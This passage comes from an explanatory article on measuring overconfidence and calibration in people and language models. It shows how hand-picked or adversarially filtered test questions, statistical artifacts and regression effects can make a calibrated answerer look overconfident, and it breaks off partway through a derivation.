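# How the choice of test questions produces apparent overconfidence in people and AI models

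## How overconfidence is measured, and why the choice of questions matters

In research on judgment, overconfidence is an excess of confidence over accuracy. A person who is 90% sure of each answer in a quiz and gets 75% of them right is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Psychologists have studied this gap for decades, mostly with general-knowledge questions, and AI researchers now apply much the same method to language models, the programs behind chatbots. In both fields, the size of the gap depends on which questions the researchers choose.

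Rome is about one degree of latitude farther north than New York. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) write in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that almost everyone gets this wrong when asked which city is farther north, and that this pair is likely to appear in a general-knowledge test while Berlin and Rome is not. If someone answered a hundred questions like the one about New York with an average confidence of 80% and got ten right, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be 70 percentage points, an extreme case of overconfidence. Yet the same person might be 80% confident and right 80% of the time on city pairs chosen at random.

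### Asking for an answer and a confidence

In the standard psychology task, participants choose between two answers and then state the probability that their choice is correct, from 50% to 100%. In an example from *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989), participants check whether they think London or New York is farther north, then circle one of six values from 50% to 100% in steps of ten. The scale starts at 50% because a pure guess between two answers is right half the time. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, explained this to participants in the instructions, along with the fact that a response of .6 means about 6 chances in 10 of being right.

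Tests of AI models often use open questions instead, with no options to choose from. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that can be run with a prompt such as "Please give your best guess, along with your confidence as a percentage". Models taking *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of very difficult academic questions, likewise give an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. When a test does list options, researchers can ask for a probability for each. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with eleven models, rescaled the probabilities when they didn't add up to 1, and used the probability each model gave its chosen option as its confidence.

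The lowest reasonable confidence depends on the question format. A blind guess at an open question is almost never right, so a model with no idea of the answer should state a confidence near 0%. On a two-alternative question, the lowest possible confidence is 50%, so someone misled into choosing the wrong answer will appear overconfident by at least 50 percentage points on that item.

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence without asking for it. The SimpleQA researchers asked a model the same question 100 times and counted how often each answer came back, assuming that a model repeats an answer more often when it is more confident. That frequency is a separate measurement from the percentage a model states. Here, a model is overconfident when its stated percentage is higher than its accuracy.

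### The overconfidence score and calibration error

The overconfidence score is the mean stated confidence minus the proportion of answers that are correct. A positive score means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Ten invented answers to two-alternative questions show how it works:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Proportion correct | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
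| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 4 | 3 | 75% | −5 |
| 100% | 4 | 3 | 75% | +25 |
| All ten | 10 | 7 | 70% | +8 |

Two of the ten answers are given with 50% confidence, four with 70% and four with 100%, so mean confidence is 78%. Seven answers are right, or 70%, so the overconfidence score is +8 points.

The first three rows also give a calibration curve, which plots the proportion correct against stated confidence. Someone is well calibrated if the two match, so that 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are right. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. In the table, almost all the overconfidence is in the answers given as certain. The −5 at 70% means little, since nobody can get exactly 70% of four questions right. Plous writes in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that a reliable assessment requires hundreds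 of judgments.

Calibration error condenses the curve into one number. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps without their signs, giving each bin weight in proportion to its number of answers. With $n_m$ of the $N$ answers in bin $m$, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\right|$$

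For the ten answers that is 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 25, or 12 points. The root-mean-square version squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end, which gives large gaps more influence:

$$\text{RMS-CE} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\right)^2}$$

Here it comes to about 16 points.

Researchers define the bins differently, so the same answers can yield different errors. Michael and colleagues used ten equal-width intervals plus an eleventh bin for a confidence of exactly 1. *AssertBench* (2025), a test of self-assertion in language models, sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups of 50. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of Humanity's Last Exam, applies the root-mean-square formula with groups of 100 to newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

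### Why calibration error cannot show overconfidence by itself

Both versions of calibration error ignore the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a second person also answers ten questions: four at 50% confidence with three right, four at 80% with three right, and two at 100% with both right. The gaps are −25, +5 and 0 points. Expected calibration error is again 12 points and root-mean-square error is again about 16, but mean confidence is 72% and 80% of the answers are correct, so the overconfidence score is −8.

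Real data show the same pattern. In their 1980 study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared twelve untrained people with eight experts who knew the research on overconfidence, including themselves. An unsigned calibration score, the mean squared gap, was .0118 for the untrained group and .0100 for the experts, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the untrained group was overconfident by 5.7 points on average, while the experts were underconfident by 6.8, apparently because they had tried too hard to avoid overconfidence.

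*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model that answers every question correctly but states 0% confidence each time. Its calibration error is 100%, the worst possible, and its overconfidence score is −100. Milder cases occur in practice. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a comparison of fifteen recent models, includes questions whose answers nobody could know. On these, the models tended to state 25% confidence even though they were right far more often. This underconfidence was the largest source of miscalibration in the comparison.

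A model's accuracy can sometimes show whether its calibration error comes mainly from overconfidence or underconfidence. Confidence cannot go below zero, so in any bin it can fall short of accuracy by at most the accuracy itself. Underconfidence can therefore add at most the overall proportion correct to the expected calibration error. If a model gets 10% of a test right and has an expected calibration error of 70 points, at least 60 of those points must come from overconfidence. This bound is too loose to help on tests where models get half or more of the questions right.

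The overconfidence score can also hide errors, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. Plous gives the example of a person who is 60% sure of half the answers and 100% sure of the rest, and right 80% of the time in both groups. The score is zero, but the expected calibration error is 20 points. The signed score is still the right measure of whether confidence is too high overall, which is why Michael and colleagues borrowed it from psychology. Across all their question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy was 79%, a score of +9.

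### Overconfidence on hard sets, underconfidence on easy ones

That figure is close to a classic result with people. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published in 1977, participants were on average 72.4% sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions and got 63.8% right, a score of +8.6. Other tasks were harder. When participants judged whether each of twelve children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance, with a mean confidence of 68%. When they read market reports on twelve stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall, they were right 47% of the time, with a mean confidence of 65%.

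The better-known finding was that overconfidence was largest on question sets where accuracy was near chance, shrank as accuracy rose, and became underconfidence on the easiest sets. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) places the 1977 crossover from overconfidence to underconfidence at about 75% correct, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff later cited their estimate as approximately 80%.

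The 1977 analysis sorted questions into hard and easy by how many participants got them right, which inflates the difference between the two sets. Its authors acknowledged this weakness in 1980, and for that year's study they set the difficulty of the questions in advance. Each of the 500 questions depended on two numbers, such as the populations of two cities, and counted as hard when the numbers were close together. The effect still appeared. Ten of the twelve untrained participants were underconfident on the easy half, where people got 81% right overall, and the group as a whole was overconfident on the hard half.

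The crossover between overconfidence and underconfidence also varied by group. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that it fell at about 78% correct for the untrained participants, 63% for fifteen people who had earlier practised with feedback on their calibration, and 58% for the experts. The practised group had the best calibration scores in the study, but the researchers conceded that it might just have been lucky to get a test of the right difficulty. Psychologists still dispute how much of the hard-easy effect comes from judgment and how much from statistical noise. Either way, readers can learn little about a person from a single overconfidence score if they don't know how difficult the test was.

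### Three ways to assemble a test

Question-setters control more than difficulty. A researcher can define a population of questions, such as all pairs of large German cities, and draw from it at random. In the resulting representative sample, clues are about as reliable as they are in the population, apart from chance variation. Gigerenzer and colleagues wrote in 1991 that apparently no study of confidence in knowledge had sampled questions this way before their own experiments.

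Most researchers had picked questions by hand. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had their secretaries choose 500 questions from almanacs. Their admittedly vague instructions were to keep the test neither too hard nor too easy and to leave out deceptive items, meaning those that most people might get wrong. Other question-setters take less care, or have reason to include surprising facts because they are testing the limits of a person's knowledge. Juslin and colleagues argue that this habit unintentionally fills tests with "trick items", though they acknowledge that hand-picked sets range from heavily slanted to practically equivalent to random draws.

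AI researchers have added a more systematic method, the adversarial filter, which keeps or favours questions that one or more models answered wrongly. The Humanity's Last Exam team tried to filter out questions that existing models could answer, and describes the low scores on the test as partly by design. Such a filter lowers the proportion of correct answers before anyone has measured confidence. Hand-picked and filtered sets are both selected samples, not random draws from a defined population.

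### Hard questions and misleading questions

Whether selection produces overconfidence depends on the kind of question it favours. Here, a question is hard when the answerer has little evidence for any answer and knows it. A question is misleading when a clue that usually works points to the wrong answer, so the answerer has no warning and stays confident.

Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of a person asked which of two German cities is larger. The person might consider which one has a football team in the Bundesliga, the country's top division. In the 1988/89 season, in pairs of West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants where only one had such a team, that city was the larger in 91% of cases. This percentage is the clue's validity. On their theory, a person who relies on the clue picks the city with the team and states a confidence equal to the clue's validity, which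 the person has learned fairly accurately from experience. Over all such pairs, this person is 91% confident and 91% right. If a quiz-writer instead chooses pairs so that the city with the team is the smaller one in half of them, the same person with the same knowledge is still 91% confident but only 50% right, which gives an overconfidence score of +41.

If a person has no clue about any pair in a set, guesses, and says 50%, accuracy is again about 50%, but the overconfidence score is zero. This set and the previous one have about the same proportion correct, so sorting questions by that proportion, as in 1977, labels both "hard". People without useful clues can still be overconfident. Those who judged the children's drawings were close to chance in accuracy but claimed 68%, which could mean that some drawings misled them or that they overrated thin evidence.

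The AI results are ambiguous in the same way. "Humanity's Last Exam" interprets the models' high calibration errors as a failure to recognise questions beyond their abilities. But on the account that Gigerenzer and colleagues gave for people, a well-adjusted answerer would also show a large gap between confidence and accuracy on questions chosen because they were exceptions. Giving the same answerer a random sample of questions on the same subject would help show how much of the gap comes from the answerer and how much from the test. A gap created by selection should disappear on the random sample, while a general habit of claiming too much should persist.

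## The arithmetic of choosing questions by whether they were answered wrongly

A filter that keeps wrongly answered questions more often than correctly answered ones makes even a perfectly calibrated answerer look overconfident. The size of the effect can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new information. The calculation uses the answerer's confidence and the filter's retention ratio $k$, which is the chance that a question stays in the test if the answerer got it right, divided by the chance that it stays if the answerer got it wrong. If a researcher keeps every wrong answer and one right answer in ten, $k$ is 0.1. Keeping questions without regard to correctness gives a $k$ of 1, and discarding every right answer gives 0.

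### From confidence to accuracy after filtering

Take all the questions on which a calibrated answerer stated confidence $p$. A share $p$ of the answers are right and a share $1-p$ are wrong. If the filter keeps right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, the shares that remain are $ap$ right and $b(1-p)$ wrong. Accuracy on the remaining questions is therefore

$$\frac{ap}{ap+b(1-p)}=\frac{kp}{kp+1-p},\qquad k=\frac{a}{b}$$

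Before filtering, the odds of a right answer are $p$ to $1-p$. Afterwards they are $kp$ to $1-p$, so the filter multiplies the odds by $k$ at every confidence level. With a $k$ of 0.1, the odds for answers given with 90% confidence fall from 9:1 to 0.9:1, which is an accuracy of 47%. The stated confidence is still 90%, because the answerer gave it without knowing that anyone would filter the questions.

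Machine-learning researchers know this formula from a different problem. Fraudulent transactions are rare, so developers of fraud detectors often discard most of the genuine ones at random before training. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, used Bayes' rule to derive how this changes the probability that a given transaction is fraudulent. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, write the correction as adding the same constant, $\log k$, to the log-odds at every probability.

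The table shows how often a calibrated answerer is right after filters of different strengths.

| Stated confidence | $k$ = 1 | $k$ = 0.5 | $k$ = 0.2 | $k$ = 0.1 | $k$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 43% | 23% | 13% | 1% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 44% | 29% | 4% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 64% | 47% | 8% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 91% | 50% |

For a given $k$, the gap between confidence and accuracy is widest at a confidence of $1/(1+\sqrt{k})$, where it reaches $(1-\sqrt{k})/(1+\sqrt{k})$. With a $k$ of 0.1, the widest gap is 52 points, at 76% confidence and 24% accuracy. At 100% confidence there is no gap, because a calibrated answerer is never wrong when certain, so there are no wrong answers for the filter to favour. Selection alone therefore cannot explain errors made at 100% confidence, unless the confidence was rounded. If an answerer rounds 99% up to 100%, a filter with a $k$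 of 0.01 leaves only about half of those answers right.

### A worked example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a calibrated answerer is 90% confident on 500 questions and 60% confident on another 500. A test-maker keeps every question the answerer got wrong and a random tenth of those it got right. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Stated confidence | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Wrong after | Accuracy after |
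|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| 60% | 300 | 200 | 30 | 200 | 13% |
| All | 750 | 250 | 75 | 250 | 23% |

Accuracy falls from 75% to 23%, while mean confidence falls only from 75% to 69%. Mean confidence falls because the 60% questions now make up 230 of the remaining 325. The overconfidence score rises from zero to +46 points, although the answerer was perfectly calibrated on the full set. Expected calibration error is also 46 points, because accuracy is below confidence in both groups.

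The football clue described by Gigerenzer and colleagues fits the same formula. When its validity drops from 91% to 50%, the odds that it works fall from about 10:1 to 1:1, which gives a retention ratio of about 0.1, as in the example.

A single $k$ describes the whole test only if the test-maker drops right answers at random. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues make the equivalent assumption about genuine transactions. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports a case where this assumption fails. Some developers balance their data by interpolating between real examples of the rare class to create artificial ones. This changes what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is, and the correction formula then fails to improve calibration. Similarly, a writer who composes new questions to trip up a model changes the kind of questions on the test as well as the share answered wrongly. The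 test-maker may also drop a larger share of right answers at some confidence levels than at others. The formula then still holds at each level, but with a different $k$ for each.

### Choosing questions by the answerer's confidence

A harder test doesn't have to produce overconfidence. If the test-maker keeps only the 500 questions on which the answerer was 60% confident, accuracy falls from 75% to 60%, but so does mean confidence, and the overconfidence score stays at zero. Adding a random 50 of the questions answered with 90% confidence brings both accuracy and mean confidence to 63%. In both cases the test-maker chose questions by confidence, without checking which answers were right, so answers given with 60% confidence are still right 60% of the time.

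Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, prove a general version of this result. Selection preserves calibration if the stated confidence is accurate given all the information that decides which answers to keep. In their experiments, a simple selection rule broke that condition. They had a model score candidate answers to a problem and kept the one with the highest score. Without this selection, answers that the model rated at 80–90% confidence were right 92% of the time. When they picked the best of 32 candidates, answers in the same confidence range were right only 78% of the time.

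The researchers selected answers without using the correct ones, but they compared each answer's score with 31 others. Picking the highest score favours answers whose scores are too high by chance. The other scores are also evidence of the problem's difficulty, which the highest score may not reflect. Choosing by confidence is therefore harmless only when the choice depends on a calibrated answerer's confidence in that question and on nothing else related to whether the answer is correct.

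Choosing questions by topic can also change measured calibration. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) gives an example of a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on cases with a certain feature and miscalibrated on the rest, so keeping only the cases with that feature brings the calibration error to zero. A test-maker could do the reverse and choose a subject on which the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time. The model really would be overconfident on that subject, even if its overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out across all subjects.

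### Statistics computed only on wrong answers

If a test-maker discards every question that was answered correctly, $k$ is 0, and the formula gives an accuracy of zero at every confidence level below 100%. The overconfidence score then equals the mean confidence. The same is true when researchers ask a full set of questions but compute a statistic, such as "confidence when wrong", from the errors alone.

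In the 1,000-question example, the calibrated answerer made 50 errors at 90% confidence and 200 at 60%, so its mean confidence was 66% when wrong and 78% when right. On their own, these averages could make the answerer look badly overconfident, even though it is calibrated. The 12-point gap could also suggest that it can barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. That conclusion has some merit, since the answerer has only two confidence levels and gives both right and wrong answers at each.

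Forecasters face the same problem. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, considers a supermarket that predicts the average daily sales of each item. Every such prediction is above zero, so the items that nobody bought on a given day all look over-forecast, even if the predictions are perfectly calibrated. Grouping the items by predicted sales avoids the problem. If the predictions are calibrated, items with a forecast of two should have average sales of about two. A calibration curve groups answers by confidence in the same way.

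Judging forecasts by selected outcomes can also reward bad ones. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 observations and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each ideal forecast. Over all the observations, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over roughly the highest 5% of observations, however, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35. Measuring confidence only on wrong answers has a similar flaw, because an answerer who says 0% every time gets the best possible result, however many of the answers are right.

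Two papers on language models contain statistics of this kind alongside more informative ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six AI labs, reports that the models stated 72% of their wrong answers with a confidence of 80 or more out of 100. A calibrated answerer can produce the same figure. If it is 90% sure of each of 900 answers and 65% sure of each of another 100, it should get 90 of the first group and 35 of the second wrong, so 72% of its 125 wrong answers were given with 90% confidence. The audit provides better evidence by grouping answers by confidence. When OpenAI's model gave a confidence between 90 and 100, its average confidence was about 98% and it was right about 82% of the time. This 16-point gap is real for those questions, but it doesn't show how the model would do on questions chosen differently.

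*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds no clear difference between models' confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. It also compares a model's confidence in an answer when the model gave it and when a user did. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0% when they came from the user but as high as 60% when they came from the model. A confidence of 60% in a wrong answer proves little by itself, for the reasons above. The comparison is stronger evidence because the answers are wrong in both conditions and only their apparent source differs.

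### Filtering with one model and testing another

People who build AI tests from questions that models failed usually use them to test other models, including newer ones. The retention ratio for each of these other models depends on how much its errors overlap with those of the model used as the filter.

Suppose a test-maker keeps only the questions that model A gets wrong and gives them to model B. Suppose also that A correctly answers 90% of the questions that B would get right and 50% of those that B would get wrong. A question then has a 10% chance of being kept if B would get it right and a 50% chance if B would get it wrong, so $k$ for B is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2. If that ratio is the same at every confidence level, B will be right on 64% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence and 23% of those it gives with 60% confidence.

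In this illustration, B is the calibrated answerer from the 1,000-question example. B gets 75 of the 200 remaining questions right, so its accuracy is 37.5%. Its mean confidence is 70.5%, which gives it an overconfidence score of +33. This is lower than the +46 in the earlier example, but B appears overconfident even though nobody looked at its answers when choosing the questions. If A had been equally likely to fail whether B was right or wrong, $k$ would have been 1 and B's score would have stayed at zero.

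In practice, models' errors overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set of 349 models, whose questions mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even those with different developers and architectures.

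Agreement was even stronger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Keeping only the questions that all fifteen got wrong would therefore have left just 1.6% of the set, while selecting by one model's errors would have kept many questions that other models could answer.

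These agreement rates don't give a value for $k$, which depends on how much likelier one model is to fail when the other does. The rates only describe which wrong answer two models choose once both have failed. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a measure that reflects both. For each pair among 38 models, they took the cases where at least one model was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then corrected for chance, so that 0 meant no more agreement than expected and 1 meant the maximum possible. The pairs whose writing was most similar, as measured by data compression, averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. Choosing a dissimilar model as the filter might therefore reduce the overlap but would probably not remove it.

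Even a high rate of joint failure may not make B look overconfident. If the shared failures are on hard questions and B's low confidence already reflects the difficulty, A's failure adds no information about whether B is right at a given confidence level, and $k$ at that level is 1. The filter makes B look overconfident only when B, at the same confidence level, is wrong more often on the questions A failed than on the others, as with misleading questions. Shared wrong answers suggest that such questions exist, but none of these three studies compared overlap at matched levels of confidence.

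Experiments show that filtering a test with one model can also lower other models' accuracy. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four existing test sets with each of 18 language models in turn. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representations and removed the examples that these classifiers usually got right. Stronger filter models generally made the tests harder for all the models. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

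The filter also multiplies the odds of a right answer on the whole test by $k$, so $k$ can be calculated from these scores. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, its odds of a right answer fall from 9 to about 0.8, so $k$ is about 0.09. The drop was larger when the tested model and the filter came from the same pretrained model, so $k$ depends on both the tested model and the filter. The filter also kept a disproportionate share of examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may have been defensible answers. Phang and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, so their results show that filters transfer between models but not how much overconfidence results.

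### Errors that repeat and errors of luck

When the filtered model retakes its own test, its score depends on whether it repeats its errors. A model that is right on 90% of a group of questions may answer the same nine in ten correctly every time and always get the rest wrong, or it may have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt.

Under the second description, a wrong answer is bad luck. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, defines perfect calibration as stated confidence that equals the judge's own probability of choosing the right answer on each question. If an answerer calibrated in this way retries the 325 remaining questions in the 1,000-question example, its earlier failures don't affect its chances. It gets about 90% of the 95 high-confidence questions right and about 60% of the other 230, or 69% overall. Accuracy again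 matches confidence, so the overconfidence score returns to zero. Accuracy is still below the original 75% because the filter removed more of the easier questions. If every answer repeats exactly, a second attempt gives 23% again and the score stays at +46.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, tried to separate errors caused by false beliefs from chance errors by presenting each question with two different sets of documents. When a model got the first version wrong, an error on the second was 10.7 times as likely for Gemini, 6.8 times for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 times for Mistral's model. The paper treated a ratio of 1 as pure chance and concluded that the overwhelming majority of errors came from false beliefs.

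But luck can also produce high ratios if some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model always answers half the questions correctly and picks at random between two options on the rest. If it gets a question wrong, it must have been guessing, so the chance of a second error on that question is 50%. If it gets a question right, the chance that it was guessing is one in three, so the chance of an error next time is about 17%. The ratio is 3, the same as Mistral's, although the model holds no false beliefs. If it always answers 90% of the questions correctly and guesses on the rest, the ratio is 19. The same wrong answer over many attempts would be stronger evidence of a false belief.

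Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. Small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, typically answered between 50% and 80% of the questions consistently, even at low-randomness settings. A filter could keep or drop each of the remaining questions depending on which attempt the test-maker happened to use. Models with 50 to 80 billion parameters appeared much more consistent, so a second attempt would probably close less of the gap for them.

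## Statistical artifacts that make hard tests look overconfident

Hard tests tend to show more overconfidence than easy ones even when nobody has filtered the questions and the answerer has no bias. On a graph of several tests, with the proportion correct on the horizontal axis and the overconfidence score on the vertical axis, this hard-easy effect is a downward slope through the points. Juslin and colleagues described four statistical causes of such a slope: the ends of the confidence scale, luck that affects both axes, noisy measurement, and an imperfect correlation between true confidence and true accuracy. Each can produce the effect alone or in combination with the others.

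### The ends of the confidence scale

The confidence scale for two-alternative questions runs from 50% to 100%, so the overconfidence score can't be negative on a test where half the answers are right, and it can't be positive on a test where all of them are. These limits matter when people make random errors in turning a belief into a number, which Juslin and colleagues call response error.

Suppose a person's beliefs are accurate, but the confidence they state is 10 points too high half the time and 10 points too low the other half, except where the scale prevents it. On a test where every belief is 75%, the person states 85% or 65%, and the errors cancel. On a test of pure guesses, the person states 60% or 50%, because the scale stops at 50%. Their confidence averages 55%, but they are right half the time, so their overconfidence score is +5. On a test where they know every answer, they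 state 100% or 90%, because the scale stops at 100%. Their confidence averages 95%, and their score is −5.

The score changes sign at the middle of the scale, 75%, which is close to the crossover in the 1977 data. Juslin and colleagues estimated the variance of response error at .02, a typical error of about 14 points, using almost 40,000 answers collected in their laboratory. They simulated judges with accurate beliefs and this amount of error. The simulated scores were about +6 points at 50% correct and −6 at 100% correct, a slope of −0.22. On open questions, where the scale starts at 0%, the same kind of error would put the crossover nearer 50%.

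### Luck that affects both axes

Accuracy is on both axes of the graph because the overconfidence score is confidence minus accuracy. A lucky guess therefore raises a test's accuracy and lowers its overconfidence score by the same amount. Juslin and colleagues call this linear dependency.

Suppose a calibrated judge takes many 20-question tests, states 75% confidence on every question, and has a 75% chance of getting each one right. By luck, about 21% of the tests will have 13 or fewer right answers, and about 23% will have 17 or more. The judge will look overconfident by 10 points on a test with 13 right answers (65%) and underconfident by 10 points on a test with 17 (85%). If overconfidence is plotted against percent correct, all the tests fall on a line with a slope of −1 that crosses zero at 75% correct, even though the judge's confidence was right on every question.

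Longer tests reduce the effect of luck but don't necessarily flatten the line. The standard deviation of this judge's accuracy is about 10 percentage points on 20 questions and 3 on 200. Results from the longer tests lie closer together, but the slope is still −1 because the tests still differ only by luck. The slope becomes shallower only if the tests also differ in true difficulty and the judge's confidence follows that difference.

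Mean confidence varies too, but usually less than accuracy, because an answer scores 0 or 1 while the confidence in it stays between .5 and 1. Accuracy also depends on which questions the researcher happens to draw, since a clue that usually works may fail on unusually many of them.

Even researchers who regard overconfidence as a real bias accept this argument. In *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) called the hard-easy effect "hardly surprising", because the overconfidence score, as defined, should correlate negatively with accuracy for purely statistical reasons.

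### Noisy confidence and two ways of grouping answers

Random error in stated confidence also produces a regression effect. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, cases grouped by one look less extreme on the other. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and a 90% chance on each of another 100. The person usually states the correct percentage but mistakenly states the other one on one question in five. The table gives the expected results.

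| | States 60% | States 90% | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of 60% | 80 questions | 20 questions | 66% |
| True chance of 90% | 20 questions | 80 questions | 84% |
| Proportion correct | 66% | 84% | |

If we group the questions by the person's true chance of answering correctly, the person looks overconfident by 6 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 6 on the easy ones, which is a hard-easy effect. Grouping by stated confidence instead makes the person look overconfident when most sure, because answers given with 90% confidence are right only 84% of the time. Over all 200 questions, mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%.

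Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this difference to explain why two lines of research seemed to contradict each other. Researchers who studied how people revise their opinions generally grouped judgments by the objective probability of an event and found them too cautious, or too close to the middle of the scale. Calibration researchers grouped judgments by stated probability and generally found them too extreme. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data by changing how they grouped it.

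They then reproduced both effects with a model in which each stated probability is a true judgment plus random error. Merkle describes the model as adding the error to the log-odds of the true judgment and converting the result back into a probability, which keeps every answer between 0% and 100%. For example, a true judgment of 90% has log-odds of about 2.2. An error of +1 turns it into 96%, and an error of −1 into 77%. The average of the two is 86%, which is closer to 50% than the true judgment is. Stated probabilities therefore look too cautious when they are grouped by true judgment.

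Grouping the same simulated answers by stated probability gives the opposite result. Someone who states 96% is more likely to have made an upward error than someone who states 77%, so the true judgments behind very high answers tend to be lower than the answers. The true judgments in the simulation had a W-shaped distribution, with peaks for statements that the judge knew to be true, knew to be false or knew nothing about.

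A later analysis of basketball throws shows how much the grouping can matter. In *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, Budescu and Johnson (2011) reanalysed an experiment in which 45 people threw three times from each of twelve spots. The throwers stated their confidence before each throw. Three throws are too few to measure someone's accuracy from a spot, so Budescu and Johnson used a statistical model to estimate each person's chance of scoring. Among throws with the same stated confidence, overconfidence increased with distance. When they instead compared stated confidence with the estimated chance of scoring, overestimation on throws from the sides of the court decreased with distance.

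Noise could account for some of this difference. If a person states 60% for both a short throw and a long one, they are more likely to have overrated the long throw by accident.

Brenner and colleagues objected that such results are weak evidence of whether people are overconfident. The two ways of grouping give lines with different slopes, but mean confidence minus overall accuracy is the same in both. They argued that if data look overconfident in one analysis and underconfident in the other, the researcher is using the wrong index. Harvey (1997) also objected that proponents of the regression account seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. In the 200-question example, the person's answers are too extreme when grouped by confidence, but their confidence is not too high overall.

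### Imperfect correlation between true values

Regression can also occur without any measurement error. Suppose someone answers thousands of questions in each of ten subjects, so that luck and slips average out. They are right 60% of the time in five subjects and 90% in the other five. Their mean confidence matches their accuracy in eight of the ten. But they are 90% confident about opera, where they are right 60% of the time, and 60% confident about geography, where they are right 90% of the time.

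The person's mean confidence is then 66% in the five hard subjects and 84% in the five easy ones, which gives scores of +6 and −6. These numbers match the table, but new questions won't remove the gap, because the person really does overrate their knowledge of opera and underrate their knowledge of geography. Subjects with such misjudgments are likely to include some where accuracy is unusually low but confidence is not, and others where the reverse is true.

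Juslin and colleagues call this population regression and distinguish it from the regression that measurement error causes. In their reading, *The False Consensus Effect and Overconfidence* (Dawes and Mulford, 1996) deals with both kinds, while the work of Erev and colleagues is mainly about measurement error. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* applies a similar argument to people's estimates of their own performance, which tend to be too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones.

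Population regression reflects real misjudgments, but Juslin and colleagues doubted that a general bias in thinking could explain it. One proposed bias is that people search their memory mainly for evidence that supports their chosen answer. That could explain overconfidence on hard subjects, but explaining underconfidence on easy ones would require people to search mainly for evidence against their answer.

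### Merkle's proof

Merkle (2009) asked what conditions are necessary for the hard-easy effect to appear at all. Let $d$ be the proportion correct on a test and $f$ the mean confidence. The overconfidence score is $f-d$. Across a series of tests, the hard-easy effect is a negative covariance between $d$ and $f-d$, meaning that one tends to be low when the other is high. By the rules of covariance,

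$$\text{cov}(d,\,f-d)=\text{cov}(d,f)-\text{var}(d)$$

The effect therefore appears if and only if the covariance of accuracy and confidence is smaller than the variance of accuracy. As long as accuracy varies between tests, this is the same as

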